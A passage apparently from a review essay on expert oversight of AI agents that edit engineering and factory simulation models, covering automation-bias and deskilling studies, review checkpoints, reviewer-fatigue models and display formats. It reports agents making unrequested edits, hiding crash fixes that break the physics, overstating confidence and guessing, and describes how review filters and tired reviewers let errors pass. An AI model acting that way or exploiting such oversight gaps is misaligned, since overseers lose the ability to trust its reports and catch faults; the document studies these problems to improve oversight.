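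A fairer test is to give the same wrong advice to people in one profession who have different amounts of experience. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) asked nine radiologists to look for aneurysms (bulges in an artery) in 20 brain scans. Each radiologist read every scan twice, at least four weeks apart, once with an AI system's markings and once without. Half of the scans contained a false marking.

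*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate how suspicious mammograms were, after showing them a rating for each image that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers made the first ten suggested ratings correct to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| | Least experienced | Moderately experienced | Very experienced |
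|---|---|---|---|
| Mammograms rated correctly when the AI was right | 80% | 81% | 82% |
| Mammograms rated correctly when the AI was wrong | 20% | 25% | 46% |
| Healthy arteries rated "certainly" clear, no AI | 63% | 60% | 63% |
| The same arteries with a false AI marking | 23% | 47% | 63% |

In the aneurysm study, false markings had no visible effect on the most experienced radiologists, though there were only three of them. In the mammogram study, even the most experienced group gave wrong ratings more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. The difference may lie in how easy the advice was to check. A neuroradiologist can check a marking by looking at one place in an artery and seeing a harmless bend, but checking a rating means judging the whole image again. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a 2026 review of medical education, likewise reports that people defer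 to an AI more when its output is harder to verify. Edits to technical models are often hard to verify, so the mammogram result is probably the better guide to them. However, 12 of the 40 suggestions in that study were wrong, a much higher error rate than that of real screening software, and the ratings had no real consequences.

Other studies also mostly found that people with more expertise cope better with AI errors. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (2025), wrong feedback lowered accuracy by 9.6 percent among radiography students and 4.3 percent among qualified radiographers. Skilled programmers also found more of an agent's silent defects than beginners did. However, *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists’ decisions* (2023), a pilot study on mammograms, found no significant difference in errors between radiologists with more and less experience.

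The aneurysm study suggests that experience helps radiologists tell patients with aneurysms from those without, and doesn't just make them more suspicious of machines. Without AI, the least experienced radiologists recognised 69 percent of the patients with aneurysms and correctly cleared 81 percent of the others, a sensitivity (d′) of about 1.4. For the most experienced, the figures were 97 and 88 percent, a d′ of about 3.1. Distrust of machines could also help experts catch errors, but it would lead them to reject many correct edits too. Medical Economics, a trade magazine, reported in August 2026 that people often override algorithmic advice even after hearing that it is more accurate than they are, and that highly trained experts do so most.

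### When the advice comes as fluent text

Agents, like chatbots, explain their work in sentences, and two recent studies tested physicians with this kind of advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) describes a randomised trial in Pakistan. Forty-four physicians diagnosed six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT. About 70 percent did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half of the physicians, the researchers had put errors into the suggestions for three of the cases.

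Physicians who received the flawed suggestions scored 73 percent on average, compared with 85 percent for the others. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points. That figure is an average over all six cases, so if the errors affected only the cases where they occurred, they lowered scores on those cases by about 28 points.

All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. The course did not make them immune to AI errors, but as Sánchez notes, the trial had no untrained group, so it cannot show whether the course helped.

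In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), Chanda, Wies and colleagues tested 46 physicians working in dermatology, 20 of whom had at least ten years of experience after their specialist training. Each answered 16 multiple-choice questions and could change their answers after seeing an AI system's answers and the passages it cited from the medical literature. Their accuracy rose from 71 to 83 percent.

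In 48 cases the physician was right at first and the AI was wrong. Physicians kept their correct answer in 31 of these (65 percent). They did so far more often when they thought none of the cited passages supported the AI's answer (23 of 25 cases) than when they thought at least one did (eight of 23). The cited passages were often about the right disease but didn't establish the answer. Physicians who already doubted themselves may have found the passages more convincing, so the citations did not necessarily change their minds.

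These physicians also made the opposite mistake about as often. When they were wrong and the AI was right, they stayed wrong in 36 percent of cases instead of switching to the AI's answer.

AI advice can also mislead reviewers by leaving out a problem. Sánchez describes an experiment in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On cancers that the AI had missed, their median detection rate fell from 71 percent without AI to 39 percent with it. The test set contained far more AI errors than a clinic would see, but engineers may well make the same mistake with an agent's list of changes. If the list leaves out a boundary condition, the reviewer may be less likely to check it than if there were no list.

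### Three kinds of knowledge

Radiologists can usually judge a scan from their knowledge of anatomy and disease. A reviewer of a technical model needs to know the physical or scientific domain, the particular model and its history, and how agents typically fail. Someone can be an expert in one of these and ignorant of the others.

Suppose an engineer has a finite element model of a steel bracket that holds a hot pump. The engineer tells an agent to change the material to aluminium and apply a safety factor of 1.5 to the load. The agent makes three errors, but the model still runs.

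Suppose an agent changes a bracket in a model from steel to aluminium. It lowers the stiffness to that of aluminium but leaves the thermal expansion at the value for steel. Aluminium expands about twice as much per degree of heating, so the bracket in the model grows only about half as much as it should. A mechanical engineer who has never seen the model can catch this error from domain knowledge, because they would expect both numbers to change.

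An engineer asks an agent to apply a safety factor of 1.5 to the load on a bracket, and the agent raises the load from 3,000 newtons to 4,500. But the 3,000 newtons already included the factor, which a colleague had applied to the true load of 2,000 newtons last year. A reviewer needs to know the model's history to catch this error. Without that knowledge, even a stress analyst with 20 years of experience would see the requested factor of 1.5 and approve a bracket heavier than it needs to be.

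The first run then crashes because the agent's changes have left the bracket free to slide. The agent gets the model running by holding an entire face of the bracket in place, although two bolts hold the real one. This makes the model too stiff. A stress analyst would recognise the mistake on looking at the boundary conditions, but might not look, since nobody asked for a change there. A reviewer who knows that agents often stop a crash without correcting the physics would ask what the agent did after the last error message.

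Ziadeh and Knoche make a related distinction between knowledge of the domain, of data analysis and of AI, and advise researchers to report all three for their participants. Most studies report only some of them. Medical trials also offer little evidence about knowledge of a model's history, because a scan has no earlier version that a colleague might have changed.

Knowledge of an agent's failures is probably the hardest of the three to keep up to date. It comes from seeing many of the agent's errors, and a new version of the language model may make different ones. General familiarity with AI seems a poor substitute. In *Looks Fine to Me*, programmers who had used agents more did not find more defects. People also make untested assumptions about a tool. Many of the radiologists in the aneurysm study assumed the manufacturer had tuned the software to miss very little, so they worried little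 about what it might have missed.

A firm that can afford two reviewers should probably choose people who know different things. Two stress analysts are likely to overlook the same doubled safety factor, while the colleague who maintains the model could catch it quickly.

### How automation removes practice

In 1983, Lisanne Bainbridge described what she called an irony of automation. As a machine takes over more of a job, the person supervising it gets less practice and becomes less aware of what is happening. But that person still has to step in when the machine fails, and a good machine fails mainly in rare and difficult cases. Automation therefore leaves supervisors least prepared for the cases where they must intervene. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies this argument to AI agents.

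Engineers learn a lot from their own mistakes. Someone who has once typed a mean time into a rate field and had to track down the error will probably check that field for years. An engineer whose agent builds every model never makes that mistake, and so may never learn to look for it.

The best measurements of skill loss come from colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel in which AI can mark suspected growths on the screen. Sánchez reports on a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced the system with those done without AI in the three months after. Doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 percent of 795 examinations before and 22.4 percent of 648 after.

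This is a large drop for three months, but the study used existing records and had no comparison group. The patients may have differed between the two periods, or something else may have changed at the centres.

A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows the share of examinations in which they found at least one growth of 5 mm or more.

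| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The two studies measured different things. In Poland, doctors used AI for some patients and examined others without it during the same months. In Norway, participants no longer had the AI by the last phase. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may disappear once people work unaided again.

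The Norwegian result is also only partly reassuring. For the experienced doctors, the 95 percent interval runs from a fall of about five points to a rise of about two, so the trial can't rule out a loss almost as large as the Polish one. These doctors also found no more growths with the AI than without it. They may have paid it little attention, and people who don't rely on a tool are unlikely to lose much skill by using it.

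The less experienced doctors did find more growths while the AI was on, but the benefit did not last, so they apparently learned little from it. Their detection rate was higher in the final phase than at the start, but by then they were seeing older patients, who have more growths. After adjustment for such differences, the change was not significant. They had also gained well over a year of experience, which might have improved their detection by itself. Some of them did fewer than 30 examinations in the final phase, so the study could have missed a modest lasting effect.

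No study has followed engineers for months while agents edited their models, so it is hard to say whether they would lose skill faster or more slowly than doctors who use detection software during colonoscopies. An agent can take over model building entirely, which removes much more practice than detection software does, since the doctor still holds the camera and looks at the bowel. But understanding why a structure needs supports may fade more slowly than the habit of scanning a moving image.

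### Whether oversight itself does the damage

Mitchell and colleagues go further than Bainbridge and argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". Users of agents face more material than they can read, so they approve much of it after a quick look. They look for evidence and work through problems less often, so their judgement weakens and they become even less able to review the next batch.

Careless review could also make the agent worse. Developers often train and evaluate agents partly on how users respond. If they count a tired reviewer's approval as a success, training will favour confident summaries that are easy to skim, which makes careful review even less likely.

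Mitchell and colleagues answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent carries out many steps that the user has to follow as they happen, and that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. They also dispute that better explanations and logs will solve the problem, arguing that explanations can create unjustified trust and help only people who still have the skill and energy to examine them. The dermatologists who gave up correct answers because of a citation fit this argument well. Finally, they say nobody has demonstrated the claim that well-aligned AI will soon need no oversight.

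Their case is strong on attention but weaker on lasting skill loss, where they rely largely on reviews of students' use of AI, self-reports, and early evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. None of this shows that experienced engineers become worse at engineering by reviewing agents' work.

If experts lose their skills through lack of practice, as Bainbridge argues, then keeping those skills depends more on how they review than on whether they review. An engineer who estimates the stress in a bracket by hand before opening the agent's results is still practicing the same skills as before, while one who reads a summary and clicks "accept" is not.

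### Remedies and the tests behind them

Mitchell and colleagues recommend that experts regularly do the task themselves, without AI. They also propose rotating experts between different tasks, or between doing the same task with and without AI. They suggest training experts to evaluate AI output and to notice when their own attention flags. If an expert misses deliberately planted errors, employers could take it as a sign that the expert needs a break, a different task or retraining. Mitchell and colleagues base these proposals on earlier research and do not test them in the paper.

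The most direct evidence is about training, and it is discouraging. The 20-hour course did not stop physicians from following wrong suggestions, and teaching Skitka's students about automation bias helped only somewhat. Both taught about automation in general. Practice on a particular agent's actual errors might work better, but this is untested.

Rest breaks help people stay attentive, as the experiments with Mackworth's clock showed, but a rested engineer who has forgotten how to set up a contact problem will still miss errors in one. For rotation, Mitchell and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment on shifting tasks between people and automation. The experiment tested how well people monitor an automated system, not whether they keep a professional skill over months or years.

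The Norwegian trial comes closest to a test of unaided practice, since its doctors returned to working without AI and performed about as well as before. But the trial had no comparison group that kept using the AI, so it can't show that unaided work preserved or restored the doctors' skill.

Even without a proper test, a little unaided practice takes so little time that it is worth trying. A small factory model like those in the SimuLean study takes about 15 minutes to build by hand, so building one a week would take an engineer about 13 hours a year. Large models can take weeks, so the engineer might build only one part by hand, preferably one that agents often get wrong.

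A firm with enough engineers could also test the remedy by randomly assigning half of them to build every fifth model without an agent, while the others use agents for every model. After six months, both groups would build a model unaided and review the same set of edits, some with seeded errors. If the engineers who practised built better models but caught no more errors, the practice would have preserved their modelling skill without improving their reviewing.

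## When to ask the expert: specification, plan, step or finished model

An error is usually easiest to correct before the agent has built anything on it. If an engineer wants the bottom face of the cube to spread and the agent assumes that it is fixed, the engineer can correct the assumption with a short answer at the specification stage. Once the model is finished, the same correction means changing the supports, rerunning the solver and rereading the results.

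The five review points also call for different knowledge.

| Review point | Cost of correcting an error here | What the expert must understand |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | A sentence | What the user wants and how the real system works |
| Plan | A revised page or two | Which equations, elements and assumptions suit the problem |
| Single action | One repeated command | What the command does to this model at this moment |
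| Finished edit | Finding the faulty step and redoing whatever depends on it | The whole model, including what the edit should have left alone |
| Release of results | All of that, plus anything others have done with the numbers | Which results are plausible for the real system |

An early review takes little effort, but it can't catch an error that the agent hasn't made yet. For example, an expert can approve a sound plan and the agent can still enter a mean time where the model expects a rate. Experts therefore have to divide their attention among the specification, the plan, the individual steps and the finished model.

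### What a late correction costs

Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, measured how quickly missing information loses its value. They used 84 task variants, each with a piece of information removed, and gave the agent that piece after 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 percent of a typical run. They scored each task by whether at least one of three attempts succeeded.

On a set of short tasks with software tools, agents that learned the goal after a tenth of the run scored 0.78, almost as high as agents that knew it from the start (0.80). Agents that learned it after 30 percent of the run scored 0.50, and those that learned it after 70 percent scored 0.39, no better than agents that never learned it (0.40). The benefit of supplying missing inputs, such as which data source to use, declined more slowly.

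The evidence for the steep fall comes from only 18 combinations of task and language model, and the fall did not appear when agents repaired program code. In that task, agents that learned the goal after 90 percent of the run still scored 0.71, compared with 0.46 for those that never learned it. These results contradict the paper's summary, which says that information arriving after the midpoint is worse than no information. The harm from a late answer probably depends on how much of the work rests on the wrong assumption. An agent can quickly replace one load in a finished model, but correcting a wrong shape may mean rebuilding the mesh, the supports and the loads.

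Lei and colleagues counted 134 repairs over 18 runs of MarkovSim, the system that builds finite element models in steps. In 117 of them, the fault was in the step the agent was working on, so it had to repeat only that step. The other 17 repairs were for eight faults that had passed the checks on their own step and entered the model. One of those faults, the unit mismatch, could not be repaired.

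Two of the eight faults arose because the plan lacked a detail that a later step needed. Another two arose because steps that were each sound conflicted with each other. Reviewing each step on its own could not have revealed those conflicts, so approving every step does not replace examining the whole model.

Late checks also cost the reviewer time. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, watched eight people supervise agents and found that they usually confirmed the result, looked for the first wrong step, told the agent how to correct it and waited while it redid the rest. If a person last checked step i and next checks step j, the expected time to finish the task is

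T(i, j) = t_confirm + P(no error) · T\*(j) + Σₘ P(first error at step m) · [t_diagnose + t_correct + t_redo + T\*(m − 1)],

where T\* is the shortest expected time from a given step to the end, and the sum runs over the steps between the two checks. Diagnosis takes longer the more steps the person has to look through, and redoing takes longer the more steps follow the error. A computer can work backwards from the last step to find the best places for checks.

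The researchers then asked 48 people to supervise a simulated agent that shopped, edited images and played a cooking game. Tasks took 229 seconds on average with checks placed by this formula, compared with 265 seconds with a single check at the end. The extra checks shortened tasks by about 29 percent when the error came early and by 2 percent when it came in the middle, but lengthened them by 4.5 percent when it came late.

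This experiment measured time, so it doesn't show that people who check more often catch more errors. Its steps took only 10 to 20 seconds to redo. If redoing a step means rerunning a three-hour simulation, an early check could save far more time.

### How MarkovSim divides the questions

MarkovSim begins with a specification gate, so the agent builds nothing until the engineer has confirmed a written description of the problem. The engineer supplies text, drawings and data. The agent drafts the description, converts mixed units to one consistent system and compares the draft with a checklist of what a complete problem must include, such as geometry, materials, loads and supports. It then asks about anything missing or ambiguous.

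The gate requests only what the agent needs to choose a modelling approach, and leaves details such as the parameters of a complicated material law to the planning stage. Lei and colleagues defer these details to avoid overwhelming the engineer at the start, and they point out that a detailed specification usually emerges as the work goes on.

Next, the agent drafts a plan, asks about decisions the specification doesn't settle, and waits for the engineer's approval. The plan contains no code, so the engineer can object to an unsuitable element type without reading a script. People seem willing to criticise plans, since Claude Code users reject 39 percent of them. If MarkovSim's approach fails during construction, the agent revises the plan with the engineer.

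During construction the agent mostly works alone. It consults the engineer if it is uncertain, if a decision is important enough to need engineering judgement, or if a step has failed a fixed number of times. After repeated failures, the engineer can allow more attempts, discuss the problem or end the run. Any correction from the engineer becomes part of that step's specification, so later attempts have to satisfy it too.

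### What the 134 checkpoints show

Lei and colleagues tested MarkovSim on six benchmark problems with known answers, three times each. The 18 runs included 134 review checkpoints, or about seven per run. The reviewer approved the work at 79.9 percent of them and made 27 corrections. All 27 concerned engineering intent, such as the direction of a load or the shape implied by a drawing, rather than the use of the software.

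Some problems needed far more corrections than others. A tapered beam bending under its own weight needed none in three runs, while an L-shaped bracket that buckles sideways needed three or four in every run. Giving every model the same number of reviews would waste time on the beam.

The engineer was played by another AI agent, not a human. It used Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger language model than the Claude Sonnet 4.5 that ran MarkovSim. It started afresh at every checkpoint, so it couldn't tire or get used to approving. The results therefore show where a run needs judgement, but they don't measure how well people would supply it.

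Even the finding about engineering intent partly reflects the setup. The stand-in engineer's job was either to approve or to give a correction at the level of intent, and MarkovSim's checks had already removed most of the software faults. The stand-in engineer also wrongly approved a run in which the agent extracted a stress of about the right size but with the wrong sign, which turns tension into compression. Both layers of automatic checks had missed the error too.

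In *Clarify Before You Draw*, Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested a specification gate for CAD, partly with people. They trained a small language model to look for missing or contradictory dimensions and ask about all of them in one message. It then passed a corrected description to a second model, which wrote the CAD program. About half of the 2,469 test requests had such a fault. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the programs, adding the gate cut the average error in the shape by almost 90 percent.

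In that test, another language model played the user. The researchers also had people write 100 ambiguous requests and answer the clarifying questions, while CAD experts judged the outcome. The gate's average score fell from 0.93 with simulated users to 0.79 with people, on a scale where 1 means the ambiguity was fully resolved. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked the questions instead, the average fell from 0.91 to 0.70. Even the results with people may be optimistic, because the participants had the exact dimensions in front of them, whereas an engineer at work may not have decided on a dimension yet.

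### When more requests make review less safe

Turan (2026) argues in *Oversight Has a Capacity* that asking the expert about everything can let more errors through, because each request uses up attention that the expert will need later. This can happen even if early questions are useful and step-by-step checks catch faults.

In Turan's model, a filter gives each action a risk score from 0 to 100. It lets the action proceed if the score is below a threshold θ and otherwise sends it to a reviewer. After ℓ requests, the probability that the reviewer catches a dangerous action is

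r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C)),

where C is the reviewer's capacity. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action among the first 25 requests, 90 percent at the 30th request and only 20 percent from the 65th onwards.

Dangerous actions can get through because the filter never sends them or because the reviewer is worn out. The expected number is

D(θ) = (dangerous actions scoring below θ) + Σ [1 − r(ℓ)],

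where the sum covers the dangerous actions that reach the reviewer. Lowering the threshold shrinks the first term but adds requests, which raises the second. Turan calculated the best balance for three capacities.

| Reviewer's capacity C | Best share of actions to send | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the filter sends everything |
|---|---|---|---|
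| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

The table is based on 125 actions of the kind programming agents take, such as deleting files or installing packages. Turan alone labelled them as safe, needing approval or forbidden, and a version of Claude scored the less obvious ones for risk. The reviewer is simulated. Turan chose the shape of the reviewer's fatigue curve and says that the result follows from it. If reliability never fell, sending the reviewer every action would always catch the most.

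The percentages are a poor guide to engineering work for two other reasons. About two thirds of the 125 actions were dangerous, while the error rates in agents' edits are usually much lower. The simulated reviewer also makes no mistakes when fresh, but Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands even early in a session. The testers did worse later, which is consistent with attention running out but doesn't establish Turan's curve.

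### Reviewing 100 edits or all 1,000

A simpler calculation, without a fatigue curve, compares reviewing only the risky edits with reviewing all of them. Suppose agents make 1,000 edits, of which 20 are wrong, and a filter selects 100 risky-looking edits that include 18 of the errors. If the expert examines those 100 carefully and catches 60 percent of the 18 errors, the review catches 18 × 0.6 = 10.8 errors. If the expert has to review all 1,000 edits and catches only 10 percent of the errors, it catches 20 × 0.1 = 2.

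Reviewing everything stops more errors only if its catch rate exceeds 10.8/20, or 0.54. In general, selective review is better when

s × c₁ > c₂,

where s is the share of errors that the filter sends to the expert, c₁ is the catch rate on the selected edits and c₂ is the catch rate when the expert reviews everything.

These catch rates are only illustrative, but a large gap between them is plausible. An expert with 50 hours can spend half an hour on each of the 100 selected edits, or three minutes on each of the full 1,000. Errors also make up 18 percent of the selected edits but only 2 percent of the whole set, and people are better at finding things that turn up often.

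The advantage depends on the filter, as the next table shows.

| Errors among the 100 selected edits | Errors stopped at a catch rate of 0.6 | Catch rate at which reviewing all 1,000 does equally well |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 10.8 | 0.54 |
| 10 | 6 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 2.4 | 0.12 |
| 2 (selection at random) | 1.2 | 0.06 |

If reviewers who check everything catch only 10% of the errors, even a poor filter that finds four of the 20 errors does slightly better. If a careful team can catch 30% by checking everything, the filter has to find more than half of the errors to do better.

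A team can test its filter by having someone carefully recheck a random sample of the edits it let through. This works better for exposing a bad filter than for confirming a good one. In the first row, the 900 unselected edits contain two errors, and a random sample of 50 has an 11 percent chance of including at least one. If the filter were no better than chance, those 900 edits would contain 18 errors, and the chance would be about 65 percent.

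### Agents that guess without showing doubt

Agents are bad at predicting their own failures, so their doubt is an unreliable guide to when to ask the expert, though MarkovSim partly relies on it during construction. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026), three language models attempted 100 programming tasks, and each then estimated how likely its finished solutions were to be right. GPT-5.2 Codex's estimates averaged 73 percent, but only 35 percent of its solutions were right.

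A filter could still work if an overconfident agent were less confident about its failures than its successes. For the same model, a randomly chosen success had a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure only 58 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Estimates made before the work began tended to be slightly better, possibly because seeing a plausible solution raises the model's confidence. Across the three models, asking the model to look for bugs cut the share of failed tasks that received a confident estimate from 72 to 45 percent.

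Those models are about a year old, and newer ones may judge themselves better. But other studies from 2026 reached similar conclusions. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026), GPT-5.1's confidence exceeded its success rate on all five benchmarks with each of the three methods used to elicit it. *Last Step Matters* (2026) concludes that uncertainty early in a long task can't predict whether the agent will fail.

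Misread instructions are especially hard for such a filter to catch, because an agent that has settled on one reading may not notice another. *EgoUseBench* (2026) tested agents on choosing items on websites from ambiguous requests, and examined 23 runs in which a model called Terra ended with the right item. In 20 of them, the request still fitted at least two items when Terra chose, so it had guessed correctly. A reviewer who saw only the result could not tell that Terra had guessed and might guess wrong next time.

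Current models ask few questions. In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), simulated users left out some of their requirements, mostly when asking for information. On those tasks, only GPT-6 Astra (23.0 percent) and Claude Opus 5.5 (11.8 percent) asked a clarifying question more than 5 percent of the time.

Asking doesn't guarantee a good result either. In that test, when agents asked about a requirement the user had left out of a request for information, they met the requirement in only 10 of 33 cases. In a typical failure, the agent asked which year the user meant and the simulated user answered 2025 or 2026, but the website had data only for 2024. *AM-Bench* (2026) estimates that answers would raise success by about 15 percentage points when the goal was unclear, but would do little to stop agents from breaking constraints. Constraints matter for model edits because a correct edit also has to leave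 the rest of the model unchanged.

### Routing by risk instead of doubt

A filter can select edits for review based on the edit itself, regardless of the agent's confidence. Reid and colleagues recommend that automatic rules handle low-risk, reversible actions, while people review actions that are irreversible, unfamiliar or likely to have large effects. They also recommend review when the agent's confidence is low, which is sensible as long as high confidence doesn't exempt an edit.

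An edit to a technical model is easy to reverse if the old version still exists and no one has acted on the results. A rough comparison of ideas can therefore go ahead with little review, but results that will decide the thickness of a real bracket should always go to an expert. The expert should also look at the work earlier, because late corrections take more effort and because review only after completion doesn't satisfy the professional rules for licensed engineers.

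Between those points, agents' known errors suggest some simple rules. The expert could review any edit that changes a load, a support, a unit or anything the user didn't mention, and any model that ran only after the agent repaired a crash. These rules would flag the hot bracket whose entire face the agent fixed in place to get the model running, however confident the agent was. They would also flag many harmless edits and miss the reservoir model's compressibility, which the agent left at its default.

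To guard against misread instructions, the agent should state each substantial edit in numbers before making it, and wait for the person who requested it to confirm. "I will raise arrivals from 8.8 to 9.68 jobs an hour" takes seconds to read, and someone who knows that demand is now 8.8 can see the mistake. The agent has to ask every time, because it can't tell which instructions it has misread. Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira describe an earlier factory simulation system, by Schmitt and colleagues, that also made two human checkpoints compulsory.

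Compulsory questions also use up reviewers' attention, so the total number of questions needs a limit. Reid and colleagues propose a maximum load per reviewer over a given period, set separately for each level of risk. If requests exceed it, the system must slow down, pause less important agents or bring in more reviewers. This limit is hard to follow because people notice the delay immediately but don't see the errors it prevents.

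An expert who supervises several agents must also decide whose question to answer first. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, model agents that can ask a shared person, search old records for the answer or get on with other work. If p is the probability that the records contain the answer and α is the probability that one search finds it when it is there, the chance that the next search succeeds after k failures is

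q(k) = pα(1 − α)ᵏ / [1 − p + p(1 − α)ᵏ].

With p = 0.5 and α = 0.6, the first search has a 30 percent chance of success. If it fails, the second has a 17 percent chance, and if that fails too, the third has an 8 percent chance, so an agent should soon stop searching and ask. An agent with plenty of other work may do better to ask even sooner, because it can do that work while it waits. The best order for the questions depends on all the agents, so ranking questions by each agent's own uncertainty isn't optimal. In 864 simulated cases, a policy that accounted for how pairs of tasks delay each other cut costs by 18 to 31 percent on average, compared with three standard rules for when to ask.

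The model assumes that every agent knows what information it lacks and that the person always answers correctly. The SimuLean agents that doubled a demand figure twice didn't know they lacked anything, so they would never have joined the queue.

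## What to show the expert and what to ask in return

How software displays an edit limits which errors reviewers can find. Reviewers can also look at a wrong value and accept it, so some designs make them write or choose something before they can approve the edit.

### One edit shown six ways

Take the line of four machines in which the second needs 4.3 minutes per part and holds up the rest. An engineer asks an agent to add an identical machine beside it. The agent does this but makes four mistakes:

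- It enters 4.3 as a rate, so the new machine takes 14 seconds per part.
- It connects the new machine to the last buffer, so its parts skip the third machine.
- It cuts the waiting space in front of the two machines from three parts to two, which nobody requested.
- It leaves the software's default rule for dividing parts between the two machines, which sends them to each in turn. In the real factory, each part goes to whichever machine is free.

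| What the reviewer sees | Wrong rate | Wrong connection | Unrequested change | Unsuitable default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line-by-line text difference | A number in a line of code | A name in a line of code | Visible | Absent |
| List of changes in factory terms | Visible with its unit | Visible | Visible if the list is complete | Absent |
| Picture of the structure | Absent | Obvious | Absent | Absent |
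| Results before and after | Only in the new machine's utilisation | Only in the third machine's utilisation | Faint | Faint |
| Trace of the agent's steps | Buried among other steps | Buried | Buried | Absent |
| Agent's prose summary | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely |

Comparing results can mislead a reviewer here. With the new machine in place, the fourth machine becomes the bottleneck and limits the line to about 16 parts an hour, whether or not the agent made these mistakes. A reviewer who compares only throughput will therefore see the improvement they expected even if the agent made them.

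The default rule is missing from every format that lists changes, because the agent never set it. The software could also list the settings a new machine inherited, but in a large model that list would be long. Listing them only for the parts the agent added might be enough.

### Commands, code and pictures

The factory simulator SimuLean can give the reviewer a list of changes in factory terms. In the version used for its main tests, agents built the whole model with commands such as "add" and "connect" in 105 of 108 attempts, leaving a complete record of those commands. When Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira removed the commands, the agents wrote code instead, typically 51 lines in 11 blocks. They produced valid models about as often with code as with commands.

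Each command sets up a machine or conveyor that the simulator's developers have already tested, so the reviewer only has to check the structure and the numbers. If an agent writes a simulation from scratch, the reviewer also has to check that the code handles a breakdown or a full buffer correctly.

A record of commands can still be long. The agents used 161 to 299 commands to model the welding workshop, compared with about 1,000 lines when they wrote the model in Python. The record also can't show a missing command. The agents that forgot to give the operator a break left a record that listed a break for each station, and a reviewer would have to notice that the operator had none.

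Missing or misplaced parts are easier to spot in a picture. *On Integrating Resilience and Human Oversight into LLM-Assisted Modeling Workflows* (Lekshmi P and Karanjkar, 2026) describes FactoryFlow, in which a language model turns a description of a factory into a short program and software draws a block diagram from that program. The user inspects the diagram and can edit the program, the description or the agent's list of assumptions.

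FactoryFlow's errors in a test on 35 factory models included three that a production engineer could spot in a diagram without reading any code. In one model, the agent invented an extra machine. In another, it read a sentence describing one feedback connection as describing two. In a third, it was told to insert something between the second and fourth machines but replaced what was already there.

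Other errors would not appear in a diagram of boxes and arrows. One description gave delays of 4, 3 and 2 seconds for three stages, then said that all machines take 2 seconds. The agent used the first set of delays without pointing out the conflict. When a description didn't say how to divide parts between machines, the agent chose to send them to each in turn. Lekshmi P and Karanjkar used Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is now old, and newer language models probably make fewer mistakes, but a diagram without numbers would still not show a wrong delay.

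Labeling the arrows on a diagram with their probabilities can help an expert catch errors that an automatic check misses. *Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) to convert images of queuing networks* (2026) describes a system that draws its models as graphs for people to check and automatically checks that the probabilities of leaving a station by each route add up to one. If an agent swaps 0.7 and 0.3, the sum is still one, but a person who knows the factory could notice the swap if the arrows were labeled.

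The way a model is written also affects how easily people can read it. Lekshmi P and Karanjkar give the example of a 100-by-100 grid of machines. It takes about five lines of Python with loops, but more than 50,000 lines if every machine and connection has its own entry, which is too many for anyone to review. The agent also made more mistakes in the longer format. For one modest production line, it made ten errors when it listed every part and two when it wrote Python.

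When a simulation uses random numbers, results before and after an edit can differ by chance. SimuLean avoids this by giving each random process its own stream of numbers, tied to the name of the machine or other element. If the reviewer runs the old and new models with the same seed, any difference comes from the edit. Without this feature, a reviewer could easily dismiss the effect of a small error as noise.

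### Why a reasonable process proves little

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested several ways of showing people what an agent did. Their three studies, published by Microsoft in February 2026, each had 12 participants from a large technology company. The agent browsed the web to answer questions or complete small tasks, which is quite different from editing a simulation. But like model reviewers, the participants had to check whether finished work was right.

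In the first study, participants supervised three tasks at once, with a full trace of the agent's steps and screenshots. They found the trace long and repetitive. Of the 31 completed attempts, 16 ended with a wrong result. In one task, the agent had to compare annual passes with daily tickets for a family visiting an aquarium. In six attempts, it couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the right answer. In another task, the trace recorded three items in a shopping cart that contained only two, and the participant believed the trace.

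The second study compared three shorter formats. A flowchart showed the agent's main steps. A text summary linked its statements to screenshots. A specification listed the assumptions the agent had made and the requirements of the task, with a tick for each requirement the agent had met.

| | Wrong results caught | Right results accepted | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
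| Text with citations | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

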